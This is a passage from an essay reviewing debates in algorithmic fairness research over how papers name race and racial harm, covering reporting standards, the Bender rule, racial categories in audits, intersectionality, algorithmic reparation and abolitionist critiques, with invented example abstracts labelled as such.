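| Group | Who is worse off, by name, and who recorded their race | "A protected attribute"; "minorities" |
| Harm | What the system does to these people and why it is wrong | "Disparity"; "bias" |
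| Comparison group | Whom the study compares them with, and the rate for each group | A single gap between white and non-white people |
| Cause | What produces the difference, with evidence, or that the study did not investigate it | "Biased data", with nothing on what made the data biased |
| Limits | The size of each group, who is missing, and where the result might not hold | "Future work could consider other attributes" |

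The following abstract, also invented, is in the style that reformers object to. The study it describes used the data in the example above and treated race as white or non-white.

> We study bias in automated tenant screening. We show that a widely used model violates parity of error rates with respect to a protected attribute. Our mitigation method reduces the disparity by 60% without changing the error rate of the majority group.

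Under the standard, they might write:

> Among tenants who paid their rent, a tenant-screening model wrongly rated 30% of Black tenants, 10% of white tenants and 5% of Asian tenants as likely to default. Landlords who follow the ratings would turn away reliable Black tenants three times as often as reliable white ones. Our method lowers the error rate to 24% for Black tenants and 2% for Asian tenants, and leaves it at 10% for white tenants. The model relies on eviction filings, but we did not test whether they explain the difference. The results come from 100 Black, 100 Asian and 800 white tenants in one city, and landlords recorded each tenant's race.

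The new version is more than twice as long, which matters when conferences limit abstract length, but it corrects a misleading claim. The 60% reduction in the first version is accurate for the combined category, where the gap falls from 7.5 points to 3. The gap between Black and white tenants falls only 30%, from 20 points to 14, and Black tenants who pay their rent still face more than twice the error rate that white tenants do.

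The rewritten abstract doesn't call the result racism, because the researchers don't know the cause. On Watson-Daniels's advice, they should still say so if racism in housing was their reason for the study. They can also object to the harm without first establishing its cause. Watson-Daniels cites the philosopher Derrick Darby, who advocates moral arguments that hold however one explains racial inequality. Turning away reliable tenants, for example, would be wrong whatever the cause.

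Requiring authors to give a cause could backfire if they started guessing, so "not investigated" has to be an acceptable answer. Some critics would call the exercise performative, but whether companies or readers respond differently to a paper that names the people harmed is a separate question. Reformers do need to show that authors would follow such a standard, and earlier campaigns in related fields offer some evidence.

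### The Bender rule

The closest precedent comes from research on language processing, where authors often didn't say which language they had studied. In 2011, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked them to name it "even if it's English". She argued that leaving the language unnamed makes work on English falsely appear to apply to all languages. The request caught on only in 2019, when several researchers independently began to speak of the "Bender rule". Bender tells this history in *The #BenderRule*, a 2019 essay in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. She suspects that having a rule to cite helped authors break the field's custom of treating "English" as too obvious to mention.

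Ducel, Fort and colleagues (2022), in *Do we Name the Languages we Study?*, measured how often articles at two conferences named the language they studied. They checked 970 articles by hand and used a classifier for the rest of a corpus of almost 14,000. In the hand-checked sample, 90% of articles from LREC, a conference on language resources, named the language, compared with 55% from ACL, the field's main conference. Some of the other ACL articles were theoretical and had no language to name, but 32% of all ACL articles in the sample should have named one and did not. Whenever Ducel and colleagues identified the unnamed language, it was English.

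These figures provide little evidence about whether the rule works, because the ACL sample goes back to 1979 and the data end in 2020, a year after the rule became popular. ACL's rate stayed at about 50% to 60% for most of the period, including the years after Bender's first request, and rose in 2020. Ducel and colleagues wonder whether the 2019 essay caused the rise but consider it too early to tell. *A Benchmark and Evaluation of Automated Language of Study Extraction* (Gagnier and Kirubakaran, March 2026) still cites the 2022 finding that about half of ACL papers follow the rule, and adds that papers often don't state the language clearly.

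LREC's rate was already above 80% in 2000, eleven years before Bender asked researchers to name the languages they study. People who build resources for particular languages have to say which ones, so the habit probably came from the kind of work they do. If fairness research is similar, authors will name groups more reliably when their research question is about a particular group than when a rule requires it.

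The comparison with race is imperfect, because authors who break the Bender rule fail to name the dominant language, while fairness researchers often fail to name the people harmed. Stating that a dataset consists mostly of white people would be equivalent to naming English.

Naming can also put an author at a disadvantage. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 15,645 peer reviews for comments that judged a paper by the language it studied instead of its merits. Such comments appeared in 14.8% of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, compared with 0.4% for papers on English. Most of these comments were negative. One reviewer wanted a paper about Korean to test its method on Japanese as well.

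Among papers on several languages, the rate was 4.2% if the authors named the languages and 0.3% if they did not. This might mean that authors can avoid unfair criticism by staying vague, but Barkhordar and colleagues warn that they gave their model only titles, abstracts and reviews, so it could miss bias about languages that appear only in the body of a paper. Nobody has shown that reviewers treat papers about Black people in the same way. If they do, an author who follows the reformers' advice could face complaints that the work is too narrow, and a voluntary norm would disadvantage the people who comply.

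### Calls to name racism in public health

In 2002, Camara Jones set out seven challenges for public health researchers confronting institutionalized racism, and the first was to name it. Few did so at first. From 2002 to 2015, 249 leading journals in public health and related fields published only 25 articles on the United States with "institutional racism", "structural racism" or a similar term in the title or abstract. Institutionalized racism was a core concept in 16 of them, and only four of those reported original research. The count excludes articles about segregation or mass incarceration that didn't use one of the terms.

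Eleven of the 25 articles appeared in the nine years to 2010 and 14 in the next five. The growth continued, and Wien, Miller and Kramer (2023), in *Structural racism theory, measurement, and methods*, describe a dramatic increase in their field's interest in structural racism. Public health therefore shows that a discipline can change its vocabulary, though it took more than a decade. Jones's article does not account for all of this change. Police shootings of unarmed Black men and the Black Lives Matter movement had drawn attention to racism in institutions, and in 2015 Jones launched a national campaign against racism through the American Public Health Association.

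The change also brought a problem that reformers in computer science should expect. Wien and colleagues worry that researchers are adopting the term "structural racism" without engaging with the theory behind it, and that their work often doesn't make clear how racism produces disease. An entry for the cause might help, since authors would have to describe a mechanism or admit that they hadn't studied one.

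### Impact statements and checklists

A conference can also require disclosure. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required a statement on each paper's broader impact, including possible harm to society. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) analyzes 1,898 statements from that year. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) uses a smaller sample to examine how specific and how certain authors were about the consequences they described, which ranged from bias and privacy to effects on jobs and the environment.

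NeurIPS did little to enforce the quality of broader impact statements. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) explains that reviewers checked whether a statement was adequate, but the conference did not reject papers for the statement alone. It sent 13 papers with good technical reviews to ethics advisers, rejected four, and required a revised statement or the removal of problematic data for seven. NeurIPS also told authors to discuss consequences for society in general, so an author could comply without saying who would be harmed.

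Language processing conferences now use a checklist that comes closer to the reporting standard. One item asks whether authors documented the data or software they used or created, including the languages and demographic groups represented. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined the answers for 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a major conference in the field. Their results for the main track are discouraging. By their count, 53% of authors dismissed the question about potential risks. When authors answered "no" and had to explain why, 44.9% wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing. In 281 of 1,809 checklists, authors contradicted themselves, for instance by saying they had used no data or software and then saying they had documented it.

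Counting words is a crude test, since a short explanation can be good. The documentation item also covers subject areas, languages and demographic groups together, so a "yes" doesn't show that an author named any demographic group.

A more promising result for reformers is Jinnath and Zhao's finding that authors met the checklist's requirements on reproducibility more often than those on ethics and social impact. The reproducibility items cover facts such as model size or experimental settings, which authors usually have at hand. An error rate for each racial group is also such a fact, if the data record race. A conference that wanted authors to name the people harmed would probably have more success asking for those rates, with the number of people in each group, than for another paragraph on social impact. Reviewers could check the numbers against the paper's results, but they would still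 have to judge what authors wrote about harms and causes.

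## The view that naming must come with a structural account of race

If a conference asked authors to report an error rate for each racial group, someone would still have to decide who belongs in each group, and that decision can change the rates. Hanna and colleagues think fairness researchers handle this decision badly because they misunderstand what race is. In their view, the field can correct its omission only by changing its concepts as well as its wording.

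### Race as a trait and race as a relation

In a typical fairness dataset, race is a column next to age and prior arrests, so it looks like another fact about the person. Hanna and colleagues argue that race is real, but that institutions created and maintain it. For example, a 1790 US law limited naturalization to free white persons. Immigrants seeking citizenship then had to argue that they were white, and these arguments changed who counted as white.

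If a researcher treats being Black as a personal trait that happens to go with a higher false positive rate, the obvious remedy for a disparity like the one ProPublica found is to adjust the scores until the rates match. The police and the courts, whose decisions helped to produce the difference, are not in the table, so the researcher neither studies them nor tries to change them. Hanna and colleagues also object that the fairness equations treat racial groups symmetrically, although Black and white Americans have never been in interchangeable positions.

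They want fairness researchers to follow public health researchers, who have increasingly studied the effects of racism instead of race. One of their examples is a survey by Rashida Richardson and colleagues of 13 US jurisdictions with predictive policing systems. In nine of them, the systems took in data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. Richardson and colleagues could identify this problem without comparing the systems' outputs by race.

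A defender of ordinary fairness research could reply that using a race column doesn't commit anyone to the view that race is natural. This seems right, and evidence of unequal arrest rates depends on such columns. Hanna and colleagues don't want to abolish them either. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) proposes replacing racial categories with "race-like" ones that an algorithm infers from patterns of segregation, partly to avoid reifying race (treating a social category as a natural fact). Hanna and colleagues reject this proposal, arguing that people would read the new categories as race anyway and that the old ones would still shape people's lives. They therefore disagree with other fairness researchers mostly about what the column measures and what else a study should examine.

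### Which kind of race an audit measures

The sociologist Wendy Roth distinguishes several dimensions of race, and Hanna and colleagues adapt her list for fairness research.

| Dimension | How researchers usually measure it | What it may be suited to studying |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question about how people see themselves | Voting, social networks, political mobilization |
| Self-classification | The box people tick on a form | Population change, rates of disease |
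| Observed race, from appearance | An interviewer's first impression | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
| Observed race, from interaction | An interviewer's judgment after hearing someone's accent or surname | Discrimination in jobs and housing |
| Reflected race | A question about what race others take the person to be | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin color, hair, facial features | Discrimination, treatment by courts and hospitals |

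The sociologist Pamela Oliver notes that a person's recorded race can change between records, even within one jurisdiction. Race can also depend on the outcome that researchers want to explain. In some surveys, people who had lost a job or gone to prison became more likely to identify with a darker group. An arrest might therefore affect the race recorded in a dataset like the one for COMPAS.

In the invented tenant-screening example, the size of the error gap depends on which dimension of race an auditor uses. According to the landlords' records of race, the model wrongly flagged 30 of 100 Black tenants and 80 of 800 white tenants, a gap of 20 points. Suppose 20 of those 800 tenants call themselves Black, and the model wrongly flagged two of them, the same 10% rate as for the other 780. An auditor who asked tenants for their race would find error rates of 26.7% (32 of 120) for Black tenants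 and 10% (78 of 780) for white tenants. The gap would shrink to 16.7 points without any change to the model.

Both audits would be correct. If the harm comes from how landlords treat people they see as Black, the landlords' records are the better measure, because self-classification includes people who escaped that treatment. If the harm comes from family wealth or the neighborhood where someone grew up, self-classification might be better.

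Audits of language models often signal race with a name, which is closest to observed race from interaction. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, showed 30 names to four models, and all four identified the intended race every time. But the names also suggested social class, to a degree that varied by model, and two models rated the Black-coded names as the least familiar. If an agent treats Lakisha worse than Emily, it may be responding to race, class or the rarity of the name. According to the paper, isolating race would take a different experiment that holds perceived status fixed.

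The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, whom Hanna and colleagues cite, would doubt that even this could isolate race. On this view, race shapes so much of people's lives that it makes no sense to imagine two people who are identical except for race. Holding class fixed would then remove part of what it means to be Black in the United States. The objection is serious for claims about "the effect of race", but less so for the narrower claim that an agent treats applicants differently when only the name changes.

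The choice of dimension also limits what a study can show when it finds no racial bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) gave models short patient cases that stated the patient's race or implied it by a name, and found no racial difference that held up across the whole study after correction for multiple comparisons. It did not test dialect or the stigmatizing language that appears in real medical notes, so a model could pass this audit and still treat a patient worse because of how the patient talks.

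### How fairness researchers chose their categories

*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined 60 full-length FAccT papers from 2018 to 2020 that were about fairness and mentioned race. Twenty-four never turned race into categories. Another 12 left the categories abstract, so a reader could substitute any groups. The remaining 24 used 14 different schemes. Eleven compared Black and white people, eight used more than two races, and the others split people into white and non-white or Black and non-Black, or used skin tone. None used the exact US Census categories.

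Only nine of these 24 papers gave a reason for their choice, and some of the reasons Abdu and colleagues found in the sample had little to do with race. One team combined race and ethnicity because the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office stored its data that way. Another protected only the percentages of Black and white residents in each community, to keep the computation manageable. A third team, whose data had no sensitive attribute, used the first column with two values instead.

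Only three of the 24 papers explained how they handled multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" category, one put them under "other" and one left them out. Abdu and colleagues worry that the freedom to choose categories lets researchers or companies hide discrimination by picking ones that show parity. The combined "non-white" category could hide discrimination by the tenant-screening model in this way.

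Abdu and colleagues also coded the values that each paper expressed. Half of the papers appealed to performance, such as accuracy or efficiency, and 45% to justice. Twenty percent valued attention to context, and the same share valued general results. Papers that emphasized performance often called race a "sensitive attribute", a term from privacy research. Papers that emphasized justice rarely used the term and more often described race as a matter of social status. They conclude that computer science shaped the field's categories as much as discrimination law did.

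The evidence for this conclusion is suggestive at best. One person did all the coding, and a paper's subject could explain both the values it expresses and the words it uses. Abdu and colleagues make no claims beyond their sample, and they note that FAccT has since become more self-critical. The counts of categories and reasons depend less on interpretation. They also show a gap in the reformers' proposal, because most of the 24 papers had a category for Black people and could have named them without explaining whom that category included.

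### What the word "Black" covers

In *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, Mickel (2024) points out that "Black" means different things in different countries. Americans generally apply it to people of mixed African ancestry, whom South Africans would class as "coloured". In Australia it can refer to Aboriginal people. An American company that relied on an Australian dataset could report its system's error rate for "Black people" without having tested it on any African Americans.

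Other categories can hide people too. US official statistics long counted people of Middle Eastern and North African descent as white, although many of them do not see themselves that way. An audit that used those categories would not show whether a system worked badly for them. A single "Latinx" category hides the anti-Black discrimination that Afro-Latinx people can face, including from other Latinx people.

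Mickel also trained six versions of a simple model on the COMPAS data, varying which racial groups' records it learned from. None used race as an input. Overall accuracy stayed between 67.4% and 68.0%, so reporting it alone would have hidden the change in the false positive rate for Black defendants, which ranged from 34.8% when the model learned only from white and Hispanic defendants to 41.6% when it learned only from Black and Hispanic defendants.

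The experiment is less informative about labels. Mickel treats the first of these training sets as one possible version of a white/non-white scheme, but researchers using that scheme would normally keep Black defendants in the non-white group. The results therefore mostly show the effect of leaving people out. Some groups were also very small. All six versions were right about every Asian and Native American defendant, probably because the test data contained only a handful of them.

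Mickel's remedy is CIRCSheets, a questionnaire for people who publish datasets or models. It asks who decided each person's race, whether people could choose more than one category, which people the categories might hide, and in which countries others will use the data. When Mickel filled it in for the COMPAS data, many of the answers were "unclear". Authors could treat a new form as carelessly as existing checklists, but even an answer of "unclear" would warn readers not to take the race column at face value.

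### Intersectionality as a list of subgroups

Fairness researchers have already tried to adopt one structural idea, intersectionality, but in Watson-Daniels's view it lost most of its meaning in the process. The idea grew out of an analysis of power. In 1977 the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists, described racial, sexual, heterosexual and class oppression as "interlocking". The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw later coined the term "intersectionality".

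Crenshaw also studied services for victims of domestic violence and found that those designed around white middle-class women did little for many women of color. Poverty, child care, job discrimination or a lack of translated information made it hard for these women to leave an abusive partner. Dividing the clients into more categories would not have removed any of these obstacles.

Computer scientists came to the subject through a statistical problem. Michael Kearns and colleagues imagined a system that approves every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are the same size, the system approves half of each racial group and half of each gender, so it satisfies demographic parity for both race and gender even though it rejects every Black woman. Kearns and colleagues called this "fairness gerrymandering".

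The usual solution is to compare the subgroups as well. In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) cite feminist and civil rights scholarship and require each outcome to be similarly likely for every combination of protected attributes. Later papers often compare subgroups but leave out the history. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) uses white women older than 60 as an example of a subgroup.

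Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that this approach replaces intersecting oppressions with intersecting attributes. Face recognition systems have failed most often on Black women, and one could respond by adding more pictures of Black women to the training data. Kong also asks why the pictures were missing, which a table of error rates for subgroups does not explain. Underpaid crowdworkers may have thought of white men as typical human beings, and development teams with few Black women may not have noticed the omission.

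Kong also sees a dilemma about which subgroups to compare. With n attributes that each have two values, there are 2ⁿ subgroups, so 30 attributes produce more than a billion, most of them empty. Researchers have to limit which subgroups they compare, and they often do so for statistical convenience. Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's gap by its share of the population. A group that makes up 1% of applicants and has an approval rate 40 points below average has a weighted gap of 0.4 points, while a group that makes up 30% and falls 5 points below average has one of 1.5. The rule therefore gives less weight to the group that fares much worse, and that group may be small in the data because institutions have excluded its members.

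Some groups are missing from the data. Airport body scanners have required the operator to select "male" or "female", so no one can calculate a false alarm rate for nonbinary travelers from the scanners' records.

Kong thinks that even equal selection rates might not be fair. Suppose 30 white men and three Black women apply to a graduate program in philosophy, a field with very few Black women. Admitting a third of each group would bring in ten white men and one Black woman, leaving the field much as it was. Kong would consider admitting two or all three of the Black women. Kong regards equalizing rates as fairness only in a weak sense and reserves the strong sense for using algorithms to challenge oppression.

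Kong nevertheless calls subgroup parity a step forward, and there are good reasons to keep measuring subgroups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that separate checks for race and gender could not have revealed how badly commercial face analysis performed on darker-skinned women. Kong's questions about the missing pictures start from those subgroup error rates. Small groups are also less of an obstacle than they were. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) bases its fairness measure on confidence intervals for each subgroup's gap, using a test that adapts to group size.

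Researchers still cannot use better statistics to determine which groups matter, and *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025), a technical paper, concedes that it is unclear when to stop dividing groups into smaller ones. A structural account is most useful here because it would give researchers a reason to check an algorithm's fairness to Asian women, whom employers have often passed over for promotion, before its fairness to Asian men who went to college on the West Coast. People could dispute that choice on political grounds, but it would not be arbitrary.

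### Algorithmic reparation

*Algorithmic reparation* (Davis, Williams and Yang, 2022) turns a structural account of race into a goal for designers. Davis, Williams and Yang accuse fairness researchers of "algorithmic idealism", the assumption that society is basically a meritocracy with some errors to remove. They argue that a system that treats everyone alike in an unequal society passes the inequality on. A reparative system would instead direct resources to people from whom institutions have withheld them.

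A conference version, also called *Algorithmic Reparation*, explains what this could mean for a hiring tool that Amazon began to develop in 2014 and later abandoned. The tool ignored applicants' gender, but it learned from ten years of data on a mostly male workforce and marked down applications that suggested the applicant was a woman, such as those listing a degree from a women's college. A reparative version would use gender openly and raise the scores of women and of trans and nonbinary applicants, with further adjustments for race, age and disability. It might also lower scores for stereotypical signs of white masculinity.

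In criminal justice, the aim would be to keep Black men out of prison. *Algorithmic Reparation* suggests that Black defendants should need a higher score than others before a court treats them as high risk, and that designers should adjust for heavy policing in poor communities of color. With COMPAS, a court might raise the cut-off from 5 to 7 for Black defendants only. It would then give a high-risk label to fewer Black defendants who would not be rearrested, but it would also miss more who would be. Black defendants labeled high risk would probably also be rearrested more often than white defendants with the same label, which would violate the predictive parity that Northpointe defended. Davis and colleagues would accept this, because they reject parity as the goal. Where a reparative system is impossible, they would prefer not to use machine learning.

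The proposal is hard to turn into a specification. A designer would have to decide how much to raise each score, for which groups and for how long, and there is no formula for this. Kong's admissions example has the same gap, since the argument doesn't settle whether to admit two Black women or three. Adjusting for race, age and disability as well as gender also brings back the problem of when to stop dividing groups. Fairness researchers also have to make value judgments when they choose between calibration and equal error rates, but a programmer can then check whether a system meets the chosen target.

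Theorists also disagree about what reparation is. Courts usually want an identifiable wrongdoer, a victim and a link between them. A higher score for this year's applicants would do nothing for women an employer turned down ten years ago. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that some theorists reject the structural use of the word for such reasons. They answer that most structural harm has no single culprit, so the legal model would leave it unrepaired. In *Redress and worldmaking*, Zhang (2023) finds the reparative approach a compelling alternative to fairness but notes that philosophers dispute the definition of reparations. The definition would matter to a programmer, because a mortgage model that compensates families for past exclusion needs different data from one that tries to end segregation.

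*The Injustice of Fairness* (Davis and Williams, 2026) now argues that repair should replace fairness as the basis of algorithmic ethics. This goes well beyond what Hanna and colleagues ask for, and it would be harder to do legally. A reparative system needs data on race or gender and has to base decisions on that data, and *Algorithmic Reparation* acknowledges that the law can prohibit both in areas such as employment, lending and sentencing. An employer can usually explain how it recorded applicants' race without much legal risk, but it could be sued for raising applicants' scores because of their race.

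## The view that algorithmic fairness cannot make the correction

Davis and colleagues reject parity as a goal but still want designers to build something where they can. More radical critics doubt that better design is the answer. They think fairness researchers could name Black defendants, describe how the police produced the data, and still help courts run a system that harms Black people. Some fault the idea of the human being that engineers start from. Others object to the field's habit of reforming systems, or to particular systems that they think nobody should use. These objections differ in the evidence for them and in how much they would rule out.

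### Man and the human

The most far-reaching objection comes from Black studies. In *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom*, Wynter (2003) argues that Western thinkers treated one kind of person, the Western bourgeois whom Wynter calls Man, as the human being in general. This conception of the human "overrepresents itself as if it were the human itself".

Wynter supports this with a history. In medieval Europe the Church defined the human as the Christian, in contrast to heretics, infidels and idolaters. Renaissance humanists redefined the human as a rational subject of the state, and Europeans came to treat Indigenous Americans and enslaved Africans as examples of irrationality. In the nineteenth century the definition became biological, and people of African descent became the supposed example of humans who had not evolved. Each definition treated some group as outsiders.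 Wynter also credits these changes with making modern physics and biology possible, and doesn't reject science because of this history.

"Overrepresentation" here means judging everyone by how closely they resemble Man, not having too many white men in a dataset. Researchers could add any number of Black people to the data and still judge them by that standard, which is why critics who follow Wynter are unimpressed by more diverse datasets.

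Christopher Dancy, a computer scientist, and P. Khalil Saucier, a scholar of Black studies, apply the idea to AI in *AI and Blackness* (2021). Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Western thinkers defined the human partly by contrast with Black people. (History)
2. This definition still shapes how people think about intelligence, including the engineers who try to reproduce it. (Theory)
3. Engineers therefore bring anti-Black assumptions to a system's goals and data, and institutions that already harm Black people put the system to use. (Theory, though one can test it for a given system)
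4. Work on bias corrects a system's outputs, and work on representation adds Black people to its data or its development team. Neither changes the assumptions. (Partly testable)

They conclude that AI ethics has to move beyond bias and representation and confront anti-Blackness directly.

Dancy and Saucier's clearest example is face recognition. If a company improves its software until it recognizes Black faces as reliably as white ones, the disparity disappears, but the police can track Black people more effectively. Drawing on the scholar Simone Browne, Dancy and Saucier connect this to a long history of surveillance that includes the lantern laws of colonial New York, which made enslaved people carry lights after dark.

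Dancy and Saucier also ran a test using ConceptNet, an open-source network of everyday knowledge whose makers had already tried to remove racial and gender bias. A companion program calculates how closely two terms are related in meaning, with higher numbers for closer relations. Dancy and Saucier used it to check how closely racial terms were related to words associated with being human or less than human.

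| | savage | beast | brute | mankind | person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black man | 0.194 | 0.324 | 0.234 | 0.045 | 0.063 |
| white man | 0.004 | 0.031 | −0.003 | 0.131 | 0.080 |
| African American | −0.107 | −0.057 | −0.050 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| Caucasian | −0.048 | −0.007 | −0.011 | 0.026 | 0.085 |

"Black man" was closer than "white man" to all eight of the less-than-human words that Dancy and Saucier tested, even though the program's makers had tried to remove its bias. But the result depends on the label, since "African American" was further than "Caucasian" from seven of the same eight words. The program also had little or no data for some terms. ConceptNet had 41 links for "white man", six for "black man" and none for "black woman". When a term is missing, the program removes letters from the end until it finds words that start the same way, and averages those. Its scores for "black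 woman" are therefore very weak evidence of its associations with Black women. Dancy and Saucier acknowledge that the unequal numbers of links make the results mixed, and they regard the missing entry as a finding in its own right, a kind of erasure.

The audit shows that one attempt to remove bias left much of it in place, but it can't show that every attempt must fail. Dancy and Saucier found the problem with an ordinary method of the field, comparing a system's outputs for named groups. They also checked 64 ethics guidelines that a 2019 review cited on justice and fairness, and found nine that discussed racism and none that discussed anti-Blackness. Nothing in that count suggests that the omissions were unavoidable.

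The face recognition example shows that naming is not enough, because a paper could name Black people throughout and still give the police a better tool. To show that correction is impossible, one would have to show that engineers cannot notice or change the assumptions they start from. Dancy and Saucier don't seem to believe this. They end with questions for developers, such as why they are building the system and whether it requires anti-Blackness to function. There would be little point in asking these questions if nobody could think outside anti-Black assumptions. In Wynter's history, the definition of the human has also changed more than once, though it has never yet included everyone.

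### Wynter's idea in use

Workman and Dancy (2024), in *Identifying Potential Inlets of Man in the Artificial Intelligence Development Process*, look for where Man enters a project. They divide development into six stages, from identifying a problem to monitoring the finished system. During data cleaning, for instance, somebody decides which records are outliers, and therefore whose data the system will learn from.

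In another of their examples, Model A is correct for everyone in a larger group and no one in a smaller group, while Model B is correct for 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one. If the smaller group makes up 10% of the data, Model A is 90% accurate overall and Model B 86%, so a developer who looks only at overall accuracy will choose the model that is wrong for everyone in the smaller group. Model A has the higher overall accuracy whenever the smaller group is less than a sixth of the data.

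This is a good argument against relying on overall accuracy, but it hardly counts against algorithmic fairness, whose researchers compare error rates by group for this reason. Workman and Dancy themselves say that people are making progress on many of these entry points. They think ethics guidelines neglect one of them, the decision to start a project at all, and they want developers to become comfortable asking why some things exist.

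Silva and Oduro drew three testable predictions from Wynter's critique. One was that researchers would describe racial harm as bias and not as a safety problem, even when safety measures had caused it. Abstracts that used the language of safety for such harm would have contradicted this prediction. The other two concerned where researchers publish work on race and what kinds of evidence safety researchers use. All three held.

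Testing a theory this broad is unusual and welcome, but a successful prediction supports a theory only to the extent that rival explanations would have predicted something else. Researchers who study racial harm already had fairness and ethics conferences before AI safety grew large, so an ordinary division of labor would produce much the same pattern. Silva and Oduro were also criticizing AI safety, though they don't consider AI ethics faultless. More than half of the race-focused papers they found came from the three ethics conferences, which published only a small part of the corpus. If fairness researchers were unable to see race, one would expect these conferences to have published a disproportionately small share of those papers.

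### Hampton's case against "bias" and "fairness"

Hampton (2021), a computer scientist then at MIT, argues less from a theory of the human and more from politics in *Black Feminist Musings on Algorithmic Oppression*. Hampton prefers Safiya Noble's term "algorithmic oppression."

1. Scientists and governments have long used Black people and other oppressed groups for their own ends. (History)
2. The word "bias" makes the resulting harm sound like an accident, and "fairness" suggests that equal treatment would remedy it. (Testable, as a claim about how people understand the words)
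3. Some systems, such as predictive policing, do harm when they work as intended. (History and political theory)
4. Reformers who make such systems more even-handed help to keep them in use. (Testable)

Hampton's conclusion is that some technologies need abolishing, along with the forms of oppression they serve.

The history includes the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades, and more recently a Google contractor that paid homeless people in Atlanta five dollars to photograph their faces for a recognition database. These cases are good reason for distrust, but they don't show how the word "bias" affects readers, and Hampton cites no study of that.

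The argument against "fairness" is stronger, and it rests on a thought experiment in which a police algorithm targets white men in large numbers. A fairness researcher could measure the disparity, and the police could remove it by targeting people of color at the same rate. Hampton points out that no person of color would want this. Fairness researchers rarely recommend such a fix, but it would satisfy their equations, as the tenant-screening example showed.

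The field's other terms are no better. Hampton finds it odd to speak of "protected groups" when the state doesn't protect them. Making a face recognition system transparent by publishing its code would do little for parents whom immigration officers had separated from their children.

Hampton also describes a double bind, in which oppressed people are either invisible to technology or too visible to it. A widely used healthcare algorithm gave Black patients the same risk scores as white patients who were less ill, so fewer Black patients received extra care. Predictive policing instead draws more attention to Black neighborhoods. This distinction limits the argument for abolition, because whether correction is worthwhile depends on what a system does to people once they are visible to it. Black patients presumably want a healthcare system to recognize how ill they are, and measuring and correcting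 the error serves them well.

Hampton's verdict on the field is more hesitant than the rest of the paper. Hampton is "unsure that algorithmic fairness as a discipline can be redeemed", because the field starts by assuming that reform is enough. This is a serious reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that the field can't be redeemed. Hampton also doesn't want to abandon computing. Hampton recommends that communities help choose research questions, that researchers get people's consent before using their data, and that conferences accept papers several times a year so that slower work with communities isn't at a disadvantage. Hampton also praises five Ugandan engineers who built a device to detect a common vaginal infection and direct women to the nearest clinic.

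### Abolishing recidivism prediction

McFadden and Alvarez (2024), in *Performative Ethics From Within the Ivory Tower*, draw the contrast between reform and abolition most explicitly. Reformers improve things within the existing world, while abolitionists try to imagine a world without the systems that cause the harm. Abolitionists follow a tradition that runs from the campaign against slavery to Angela Davis and Ruth Wilson Gilmore's work against prisons.

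McFadden and Alvarez also warn that naming can be performative, because researchers can mention racism or intersectionality as a buzzword and then carry on as before. They want researchers to identify the system of oppression that a project touches, examine what other researchers have tried, and look for harm that the research itself might do. They apply this approach to recidivism prediction.

1. American policing developed partly out of slave patrols, and the justice system still imprisons Black people disproportionately. (History and testable claims)
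2. A model that learns from police and court records reproduces this pattern. (Testable)
3. No statistical adjustment changes the history behind the records or what the courts are for. (Theory)
4. The courts' use of these models harms people in ways that nobody can later undo. (Partly testable)

Courts should therefore stop using them.

Parts of the evidence are solid. Black people make up 13% of the US population and 38% of those behind bars, and 60% of Americans live in places that use risk assessment tools. Other parts are weaker. McFadden and Alvarez say that crime rates are consistent across communities and cite a fact check on white-on-white and Black-on-Black crime. Such figures measure how often offenders and victims are of the same race, not how often members of each race offend. McFadden and Alvarez also describe Northpointe's defense as the claim that removing race from the model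 leaves the results unchanged, although Northpointe relied mainly on predictive parity. Their conclusion could still hold despite both problems, since unequal arrest rates are enough to make the records misleading.

A bigger gap is that McFadden and Alvarez don't compare how COMPAS and judges interpret a defendant's arrest record. A judge who stops using COMPAS will still see that record, and may interpret it more harshly or more leniently than the software did. An abolitionist could reply that prisons should be abolished too, but by their own definition, a court that stops using the software while prisons remain has only made a reform.

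*Fairness Deconstructed* (2021) argues more narrowly that nobody can create a fair bail algorithm from the data now available, and that data scientists should instead study how the state criminalizes minorities. This would greatly change what researchers work on, but they could use many of the same skills.

McFadden and Alvarez also leave more room for reform than their title suggests. They grant that documenting datasets and designing with communities make technology "a little better", and at one point they call for removing recidivism models only until someone finds an ethical intervention. They deliberately offer no concrete solutions because, they say, abolitionists begin before they know how to reach their goal. If their argument succeeds, fairness researchers should stop trying to repair one kind of system. It doesn't follow that they should give up on repairing medical software that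 underdiagnoses Black patients, one of Workman and Dancy's examples.

### What computing can contribute

None of these critics has left computing. Hampton's paper appeared at FAccT, McFadden and Alvarez published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, and Dancy also co-wrote Birhane and colleagues' content analysis, *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*. Their continued work in computing doesn't refute them, since people can use a field's journals to argue against it. But they all give advice that a computer scientist could follow, which would be strange if they thought the correction was impossible.

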